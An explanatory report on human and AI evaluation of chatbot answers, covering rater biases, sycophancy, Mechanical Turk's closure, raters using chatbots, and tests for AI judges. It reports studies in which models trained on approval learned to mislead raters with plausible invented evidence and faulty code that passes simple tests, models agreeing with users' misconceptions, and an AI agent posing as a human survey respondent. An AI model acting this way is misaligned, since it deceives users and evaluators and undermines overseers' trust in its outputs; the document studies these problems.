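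Conversely, raters' general impression of an answer also influences how they respond to specific questions about it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

### Confident wording and length

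To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Raters on Prolific checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that the raters and the researchers each marked as factually wrong.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd | Researchers |
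|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found twice the error rate in the authoritative answers that they found in the cautious ones, while the crowd found a rate more than two-thirds lower. A developer relying on the crowd would have chosen the authoritative version as the most accurate.

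The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each row, so the doubling could be partly chance. They had also designed the experiment, so they might have read the confident answers more suspiciously. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap in the last row, where they found about eleven times as many wrong answers as the crowd did.

The aggregation rule may have hidden some errors that individual raters noticed. Each answer typically had four verdicts, and the researchers took the most common one, averaging ties. If each rater had a 20% chance of noticing a mistake, this rule would register it only about 10% of the time, but at least one rater would notice it 59% of the time. A developer looking for factual errors could send an expert every answer that any rater flags. This would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

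Answers that raters found more assertive also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assured.

The evidence on length has the same weakness. Raters in this study gave longer answers higher scores until the answers began to repeat themselves, but some of the extra text may have been useful. Hosking and colleagues also describe a 2023 study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's contained errors. The study's explanation was their wordy, chatty style. (Arena's style control, described earlier, adjusts for length.)

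### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots often agree with users who are mistaken, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether raters encourage it. They used GPT-4 to label how the two chatbot replies in each of 15,000 pairwise comparisons differed on 23 features. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when the other features stayed the same.

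Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

In a second experiment, five raters compared two replies to each of 266 misconceptions, one agreeing with the user and one explaining the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The conditions favoured the false replies, because the researchers had selected each one as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and didn't let raters look anything up. But the raters didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, and a user who did might find agreement more attractive.

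Claude 2's preference model, a reward model trained partly on human choices, preferred a false reply that agreed with a user's misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false reply 45% of the time. These percentages describe the reward model, not people, but they suggest that a true reply may need a good explanation to be preferred.

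Newer evidence suggests that raters modestly prefer replies that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge how strongly replies agreed with users in three collections of human comparisons. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had studied, the winning reply agreed more with the user than the losing reply did in 35.5% of pairs, and less in 24.9%. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% for Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% for Community Alignment, which collected comparisons from people in five countries. Excluding pairs where the replies agreed equally, the more agreeing reply won 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third.

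Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreement is often appropriate because many users are right. They argue that raters' preference for agreement is often largest in those cases, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. Their Arena figures only partly support this, since the preference was 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims but 23.4 points when they made invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred responses that didn't agree with such moral claims, by 2.3 points. The two collections differ in prompts, raters and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these reduced the bias.

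### Training on approval

A bias matters more if a developer trains a model on raters' verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit the bias. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training with a reward model described earlier.

In one task, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. The researchers trained one version of the model on a reward learned from Arena votes and another on a reward learned from human ratings of such arguments. The other task was programming, for which they had too few human ratings to learn a reward, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests that raters wrote.

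People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Their approval rose after training in every case, but correctness barely improved.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
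|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training removed the signs that raters used to find mistakes without removing the mistakes. Before training, the reading model sometimes contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test a rater tried. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

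When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than the training method in general. The raters weren't lazy, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

The time limit probably made the reading results worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which take most people about 15 minutes to read. The models were also small and are now old. The experiment doesn't show how often a current model would mislead an expert who takes their time, but its raters had more time and better qualifications than those in many microtasks.

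Model outputs are likely to become harder for lay raters to check. Anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but an expert may need hours to find a hidden fault in a long program. As models stop making obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones will be hard to find. Crowd ratings can then keep rising after the outputs have stopped getting more accurate.

A long answer full of unchecked claims may also persuade a rater who has three minutes to judge it. In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with 6,923 people, AI systems changed opinions more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did, apparently because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Applying these results to raters is an inference, because nobody in the experiments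 was evaluating answers.

### Expert raters and marked errors

Experts don't always cost much more than a crowd. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 for crowd ratings of 200 stories, $187.50 for ratings by teachers they knew and $262.50 for ratings by teachers hired online. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that crowds can judge some qualities of a text but struggle with others, such as whether it is useful or repeats itself. A developer may therefore need experts for only some questions.

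The largest comparison between experts and crowds comes from machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated entries to WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, alongside human translations. In one method, professional translators highlighted each error and labelled its type and severity, with a major error usually counting for 5 points and a minor one for 1. In another, a crowd and a separate group of professionals scored the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows where each method ranked the human translations among up to ten entries.

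| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Official WMT ratings | 9th | 1st, 4th, 10th |
| Crowd, 0 to 6 | 2nd, 7th | 1st, 2nd, 5th |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
| Professionals, marked errors | 1st, 2nd | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |

The official Chinese–English ratings came from a crowd that compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original. The crowd rated only one of the human translations and ranked it last. Its ranking correlated negatively with the one based on marked errors. Researchers and translators provided the official English–German ratings, and they also ranked one human translation low, so lack of expertise can't fully explain that result. That translation was a deliberately free paraphrase, which raters may have mistaken for an inaccurate translation.

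The fairest test of expertise compares the two groups that used the 0-to-6 scale, because both had the same instructions and could see the original text. Only the professionals consistently ranked the human translations first, though each segment also had three professional ratings but only one crowd rating.

Marking errors added less to the ranking. Freitag and colleagues argue that it separates similar systems better, citing two Chinese–English systems that differed by only 0.04 points on the 0-to-6 scale. In their published scores, the same systems were 0.29 points apart on the error scale, but that scale has a wider range, and both gaps were about a third of the distance between the best and worst machine systems. Even so, error marking by professionals has since become a standard way to evaluate translation, as in the 2024 study of 13 translators described in the previous section.

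Asking raters to mark errors doesn't help if they can't recognise them. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), raters had to pass a qualification test before looking for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.56 on whether a summary contained information missing from the source, but only 0.19 on whether it misrepresented information that was there, which requires a closer reading of both texts. Experts can also disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about mental-health replies, and they are scarce for the hardest subjects.

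### Smaller questions, sources and tools

A developer can also divide a judgement into parts that a rater can check. Few people can verify an answer about a 3,700-word passage in three minutes, but most could decide whether one paragraph supports one sentence. Asking separate questions on the same screen may not be enough, because Hosking and colleagues' raters let their general impression affect their verdicts on facts. A developer could instead give each claim to a different rater, who never sees the whole answer.

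Small mistakes add up over a long answer. If raters wrongly reject 2% of correct claims, about a third of fully correct answers with 20 claims will have at least one claim rejected. Raters who check only the claims an answer contains will also miss omissions. In the Chinese–English translations, omissions made up 8.6% of the errors that professionals marked.

Access to sources helps only if raters have time to use them. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay rates imply that the median rater spent less than three minutes checking a pair of answers for several kinds of error. The students in the programming experiment used their tool to run the code, but their own tests were too simple. Giving them a prepared set of difficult tests would probably have helped more than letting them run the code.

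A language model could also help the rater by dividing up the task, writing tests, criticising the output or debating another model. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had mostly not tried such methods on subtle, misleading errors, where raters most need help. A 2023 study that Hosking and colleagues cite found that people relied too heavily on convincing but wrong explanations from a model.

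A trial of assisted raters should therefore report results separately for items on which the assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant raises raters' accuracy from 70% to 90% when its advice is right and lowers it to 40% when its advice is wrong. If the advice is wrong on one item in ten, average accuracy rises to 85% and the trial looks like a success. But on the items where the advice is wrong, every rater gets the same bad advice and most answer wrongly, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

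## Are the raters still people, and can AI judges replace them?

Raters working at home can paste an item into a chatbot and submit its answer without the developer's permission, in which case the developer pays for a human judgement but gets a chatbot's. Developers are also openly replacing raters with AI judges, and the best-known source of human raters has closed.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

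Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 under the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence", and at one point more than 500,000 people had signed up to work on it. The service stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. In August Amazon announced that it would close the service on 30 September. The notice, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), attributes the decision to an assessment but doesn't give the findings. TechSpot (2026) reports that the service had been losing ground to newer competitors and AI-based platforms.

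According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which the system approved the rest automatically. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, which companies use to add human labelling and review to their software.

Developers still have other places to find raters. Prolific recruited the participants for PRISM and HUMAINE, companies such as Surge AI sell human judgements directly, and Arena relies on volunteers. But these groups differ from one another and from the people who worked on Mechanical Turk. If last year's model was scored on Mechanical Turk and this year's on Prolific, a higher score could come from a better model or more generous raters. The developer can separate the two effects by having the Prolific raters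 also score a sample of last year's outputs. If they score those outputs 0.3 points higher than the Mechanical Turk raters did, about 0.3 points of any apparent improvement probably come from the change of raters.

### Pay and rejected work

Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on Mechanical Turk for full-time work after an illness in 2015 made it necessary to work from home. Amazon and its supporters argued that the platform was never meant to provide a full-time job, and others suggested that workers were choosing to accept low pay. Kauffman replies that there was no meaningful choice. Single parents, carers and people with disabilities were in a similar position. In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks on the platform and estimated that the median worker earned about $2 an hour and that only 4%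 earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Paying by the piece rewards speed. At 5 cents an item, a rater who spends 30 seconds on each earns $6 an hour, while one who spends 10 seconds earns $18. Raising the rate doesn't remove this incentive. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led people on Mechanical Turk to do more work, but not better work. Fair pay is still worthwhile because experienced raters are likely to leave a badly paid job first, and their replacements have to learn the instructions.

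Requesters on Mechanical Turk could also reject work and refuse to pay for it, and each rejection lowered the worker's approval rate, which limited the jobs that worker could take later. This discourages careless work, but it can discourage honest disagreement too. If a developer rejects verdicts that differ from the majority's, raters have a reason to guess what the others will say. For a question such as whether a reply is offensive, the developer then loses the information the panel was supposed to provide.

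### Raters who use AI

In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They looked for signs of AI use in the finished text and in records of how people had typed or pasted it. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

The Next Web presents the upper figure as a share of the platform's workers, but that figure comes from fewer than 50 summaries written for one task. Writing a summary takes much longer than pressing "pass" or "fail", so workers had more to gain from automating it. Models have also improved a great deal since 2023, and the current figure for either kind of task could be much higher or lower. In a later experiment, the same group roughly halved AI use by asking workers not to use it and making it less convenient.

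Some respondents may not be people. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys while keeping its stated age, education and opinions consistent. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. The experiment shows that such checks can't establish that a respondent is human, but it doesn't show how many respondents are machines.

Each of the usual checks still detects something.

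| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | People who guess or misunderstand the job | An AI that knows the answers |
| Attention checks | People who click without reading | An AI that reads every instruction |
| Identity checks | Invented people, or one person with several accounts | A real person who gives the work to an AI |
| Typing and pasting records | Some text that the rater didn't write | Verdicts that take a single click |

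Passing gold questions is especially weak evidence that a rater is human, because developers choose questions with clear answers, which a good model is likely to get right. A rater who passes every one may be careful or may be using a chatbot. Identity checks have a drawback too, since they exclude people who lack the right documents or don't want to share them.

A developer can get better evidence by having a small group judge some of the items under supervision. If the online raters match a chatbot's verdicts much more often than the supervised group does, some of the online raters are probably using a chatbot. The two groups should have similar backgrounds, because otherwise a difference in opinion could produce the same pattern.

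### Why copied verdicts look reliable

Using AI can make each rater more accurate while making the panel less accurate. Suppose three raters each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right about 90% of the time, and any two of them agree on 68% of items. Now suppose all three copy the verdicts of one model that is right 85% of the time. Each rater improves, but the majority is right only 85% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. Agreement rises to 100%, which a developer could mistake for better work.

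Two raters who copy their verdicts from the same model are enough to decide a panel of three. If 33% of raters do this, about a quarter of such panels will contain at least two of them. If 46% do, the share rises to 44%. Weighting methods such as Dawid-Skene would give these raters even more influence.

A developer who wants a model's verdict can get it more cheaply by asking the model directly than by paying a crowd worker who uses one. The developer then knows which model gave the verdict and can test how well it judges.

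### The alternative annotator test

A common way to test an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with the majority's. If it matches 70% of them, however, the developer can't tell whether that is good without knowing how often a person would match. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the AI judge with each human rater in turn:

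1. At least three people judge the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the AI judges them too.
2. The developer sets one rater aside. For each item, the developer calculates how many of the remaining raters gave the same verdict as the AI, and how many gave the same verdict as the rater set aside.
3. The developer counts the share of items on which the AI matched the others at least as well as the rater did, and the share on which the rater matched them at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both shares.
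4. A statistical test checks whether the AI's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of AI verdicts.
5. The developer repeats this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

For ratings on a scale, the second step uses the distance between scores instead of exact matches. For written answers, it uses a measure of similarity.

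Suppose the AI matches the other raters better than one rater does on 18 of 100 items, the rater does better on 22, and they tie on 60. Ties count for both, so the AI's share is 78% and the rater's is 82%. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI has to beat 62%, so it clearly wins. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 72%, and the same verdicts no longer count as a win because a 6-point lead on 100 items could easily be luck.

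Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd raters, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. An AI can therefore fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd rater and still pass. This makes sense if the developer is mainly concerned about the cost of experts, but not if it hired them because mistakes would be dangerous. Anyone who reports that an AI judge passed should also report the allowance.

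The study tested six models on ten data sets, although two couldn't process images. The table shows how many passed when the prompt gave no examples.

| Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 10 crowd | 6 of 6 |
| Opinions on particular aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd | 5 of 6 |
| How articles frame climate change | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
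| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| How two words are related | 8 crowd | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Comparing two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass the test on the summaries, so at least one model passed it on nine of the ten data sets. Asking the models to reason step by step often made the results worse. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models would do.

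An AI judge can pass the test even if it usually disagrees with the majority. On the word-relation task, GPT-4o passed while matching the majority only 38% of the time. The task had 16 possible answers, and two people agreed on only 33% of the items. When comparing chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but failed, partly because the test had only three experts and about two verdicts per item.

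Results also varied within a task. All four models passed when judging the colours of skin lesions but did poorly when judging whether the lesions were asymmetrical or had irregular borders. When rating the replies to queer youth, every model passed for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the other nine qualities. A single overall result can therefore hide which questions an AI judge is unreliable on.

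### Newer models and changing panels

The alternative annotator test works only if the same people judge all the items, which is unusual on a crowdsourcing platform. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes all three designers of the older test, removes this requirement. The new test draws a random set of items and three human verdicts on each, then replaces one of the three with the AI's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and the mixed panels, and repeats the procedure 300 times.

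The AI passes if the mixed panels' alpha is reliably no further below the human panels' alpha than an allowance of one tenth of the gap between the human alpha and 1. On one set of summaries, for example, the human alpha was 0.60, so the allowance was 0.04. Mixing in verdicts from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered alpha to 0.54, a larger drop than the allowance, while verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65.

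Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, in 201 combinations. The models passed in 71 combinations (35%) when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 (47%) when each used the best for it of up to five prompting methods. The second figure is probably a little too high, because trying several methods on the same items gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another would avoid this.

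Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 data sets with at least one prompting method, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on eight of 17. The task mattered at least as much as the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on four data sets, including those about persuasion, hate speech and loneliness. The raters in the loneliness data agreed very closely, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one verdict in three with an AI's reduced alpha to 0.61 or lower.

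The allowance shrinks as people agree more, so small differences matter on clear tasks. On a set of image captions with a human alpha of 0.87, the best model lowered it only to 0.85 and still failed. The test becomes too easy when people hardly agree. In simulations, an AI that answered at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own data sets, including those on AI-generated images and speech, fall below that level.

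One data set allowed a direct check of the test because its small photographs had known labels. People labelled them correctly 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for naming objects in photographs, where mistakes usually have little to do with opinion.

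### Shared mistakes

Both tests use people's verdicts as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that people and the AI judge share. If raters trust confident answers too much, as they did in the experiments on tone in the previous section, an AI judge with the same weakness will match them well. A judge that noticed the false statements would disagree with the panel and might fail the test. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every test that relies on human verdicts.

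Raters who secretly use AI also make the test less informative. If two of the three people in the sample copied their verdicts from a chatbot, the chatbot would appear to agree closely with people. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could also make an AI look good by comparing it with weak raters. They recommend publishing the human verdicts and describing who gave them.

The tests also replace only one person at a time, so a pass shows that an AI verdict can replace one human verdict among several, but not that three AI verdicts can replace three human ones. Asking the same model three times adds little because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

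Using different models as judges helps less than it might seem to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the errors of nine AI judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent judges would. In the study by Omar and colleagues, combining several prompts for the same model raised the pass rate only from 37% to 41%. A developer can check for correlated errors by having people judge a sample of items, then counting how often the AI judges are wrong on the same items.

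### Can an AI judge represent a range of views?

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if it always gives the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of people would call each reply in a set rude. On average, two people chosen at random will agree on 58% of the replies, but an AI that always answers "rude" will agree with a random person on 70%. It looks like an unusually good rater, but its answers don't show that 30% of people disagree.

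The alternative annotator test rewards this behaviour. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under the test always gives the majority's verdict or, for ratings, the average. In the newer study, 49 of the 71 passes raised agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI may be a better choice than another person from the same pool. That is a fair reading for naming objects, but for irony or moral judgements, agreement could be higher because minority views are lost.

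Their simulations of two groups of raters with different opinions confirm the risk. An AI that followed only the larger group passed at high rates, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel.

They suggest two alternatives for developers who want to preserve disagreement. One is to run the test separately within each group, which requires at least three verdicts per item from every group. The other is a stricter test that fails an AI for raising agreement too much as well as for lowering it. The second test doesn't require information about raters' groups, but an AI could keep the overall level of agreement about right and still misrepresent who disagrees. Where the range of views matters, a more direct approach is to have the AI predict the vote distribution and score its predictions against the votes of a large human panel.

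### Judging research proposals

Choosing the more promising of two research proposals is much harder for an AI judge than reading a restaurant review. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. Nobody knows which proposals would lead to the most useful research, so the paper scored the models against the researchers' preferences instead.

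Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements people felt strongly confident about, but only 49% across all judgements. Discussion didn't make the researchers agree in general, but it may have helped them recognise which of their judgements were reliable. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, while others were about whether a technique would work.

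Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how often other researchers would agree with these choices, they drew a score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with the original researcher, then compared the two proposals' scores. The estimated agreement was 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

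The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the choices, and most others matched close to 50%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, though. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Fable 5 matched 69% of the choices between proposals that answered different questions, but the published figures imply that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 choices between proposals that answered the same question. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question from the prompt improved their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

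Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored close to 50%, although both ranked near the top on general tests of AI agents. So models that are better at other work are not necessarily better at predicting these preferences. The lowest score was about 41%, but guessing could also produce that score on so few pairs.

The 60% measures how well a model predicts experts' verdicts rather than the quality of its own judgement of research. If a model recognised a good idea that the experts had missed, the benchmark would count its answer as wrong. The 77% also applies only to pairs chosen for clear preferences. On ordinary proposals, the experts' initial agreement was 53%, which suggests that one expert's verdict would be a poor oracle too.

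### Correcting AI verdicts with a few human ones

A developer doesn't have to choose between AI and human verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an AI to judge a large number of items and people to judge a random sample. The sample shows how far the AI's verdicts differ from people's on average, and the developer corrects the overall result by that amount:

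estimate = (average AI verdict on all N items) + (average of human verdict minus AI verdict on the n sampled items)

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies. People judge 400 of those replies and pass 74%, while the AI passes 81% of the same 400. The AI is too lenient by 7 percentage points on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 73%.

The variance of this estimate has two parts:

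variance of the AI verdicts / N + variance of the differences / n

If the AI and the people disagree on 52 of the 400 replies, the margin of error is 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for the 400 human verdicts alone. Without the AI, the developer would need about 585 human verdicts to get a 3.6-point margin. If the AI and the people disagree on only 12 replies, the margin is about 1.9 points, which would take roughly 2,100 human verdicts without the AI.

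A poor AI judge can make the basic estimate worse. If it disagreed with people on 120 of the 400 replies, the margin would be about 5.4 points, wider than with no AI. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the AI's verdicts by a weight that is close to zero when the verdicts are uninformative. For evenly balanced choices, an AI that matched people 90% of the time could reduce the variance by up to 64%. One that matched them 60% of the time, as Fable 5 did on the research proposals, could reduce it by at most 4%.

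The method corrects only an average, so in the example the developer knows that about 73% of the replies are acceptable but not which of the AI's passes were mistakes. The people also have to judge a random sample, because a correction based only on replies that were difficult for the AI will be wrong for the rest. The correction can also become out of date when the developer changes either the AI judge or the system under test.

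Most importantly, the correction adjusts the AI's average to match the panel's, so any bias in the panel's verdicts carries over to the estimate. If a third of the human verdicts were secretly copied from the same AI, the 7-point difference would shrink to about 4.7 points, and the estimate would be about 75% instead of 73%. But the method requires fewer human verdicts, so the developer can spend more on each, for example by paying for supervised sessions with people whose identity and skills are known.
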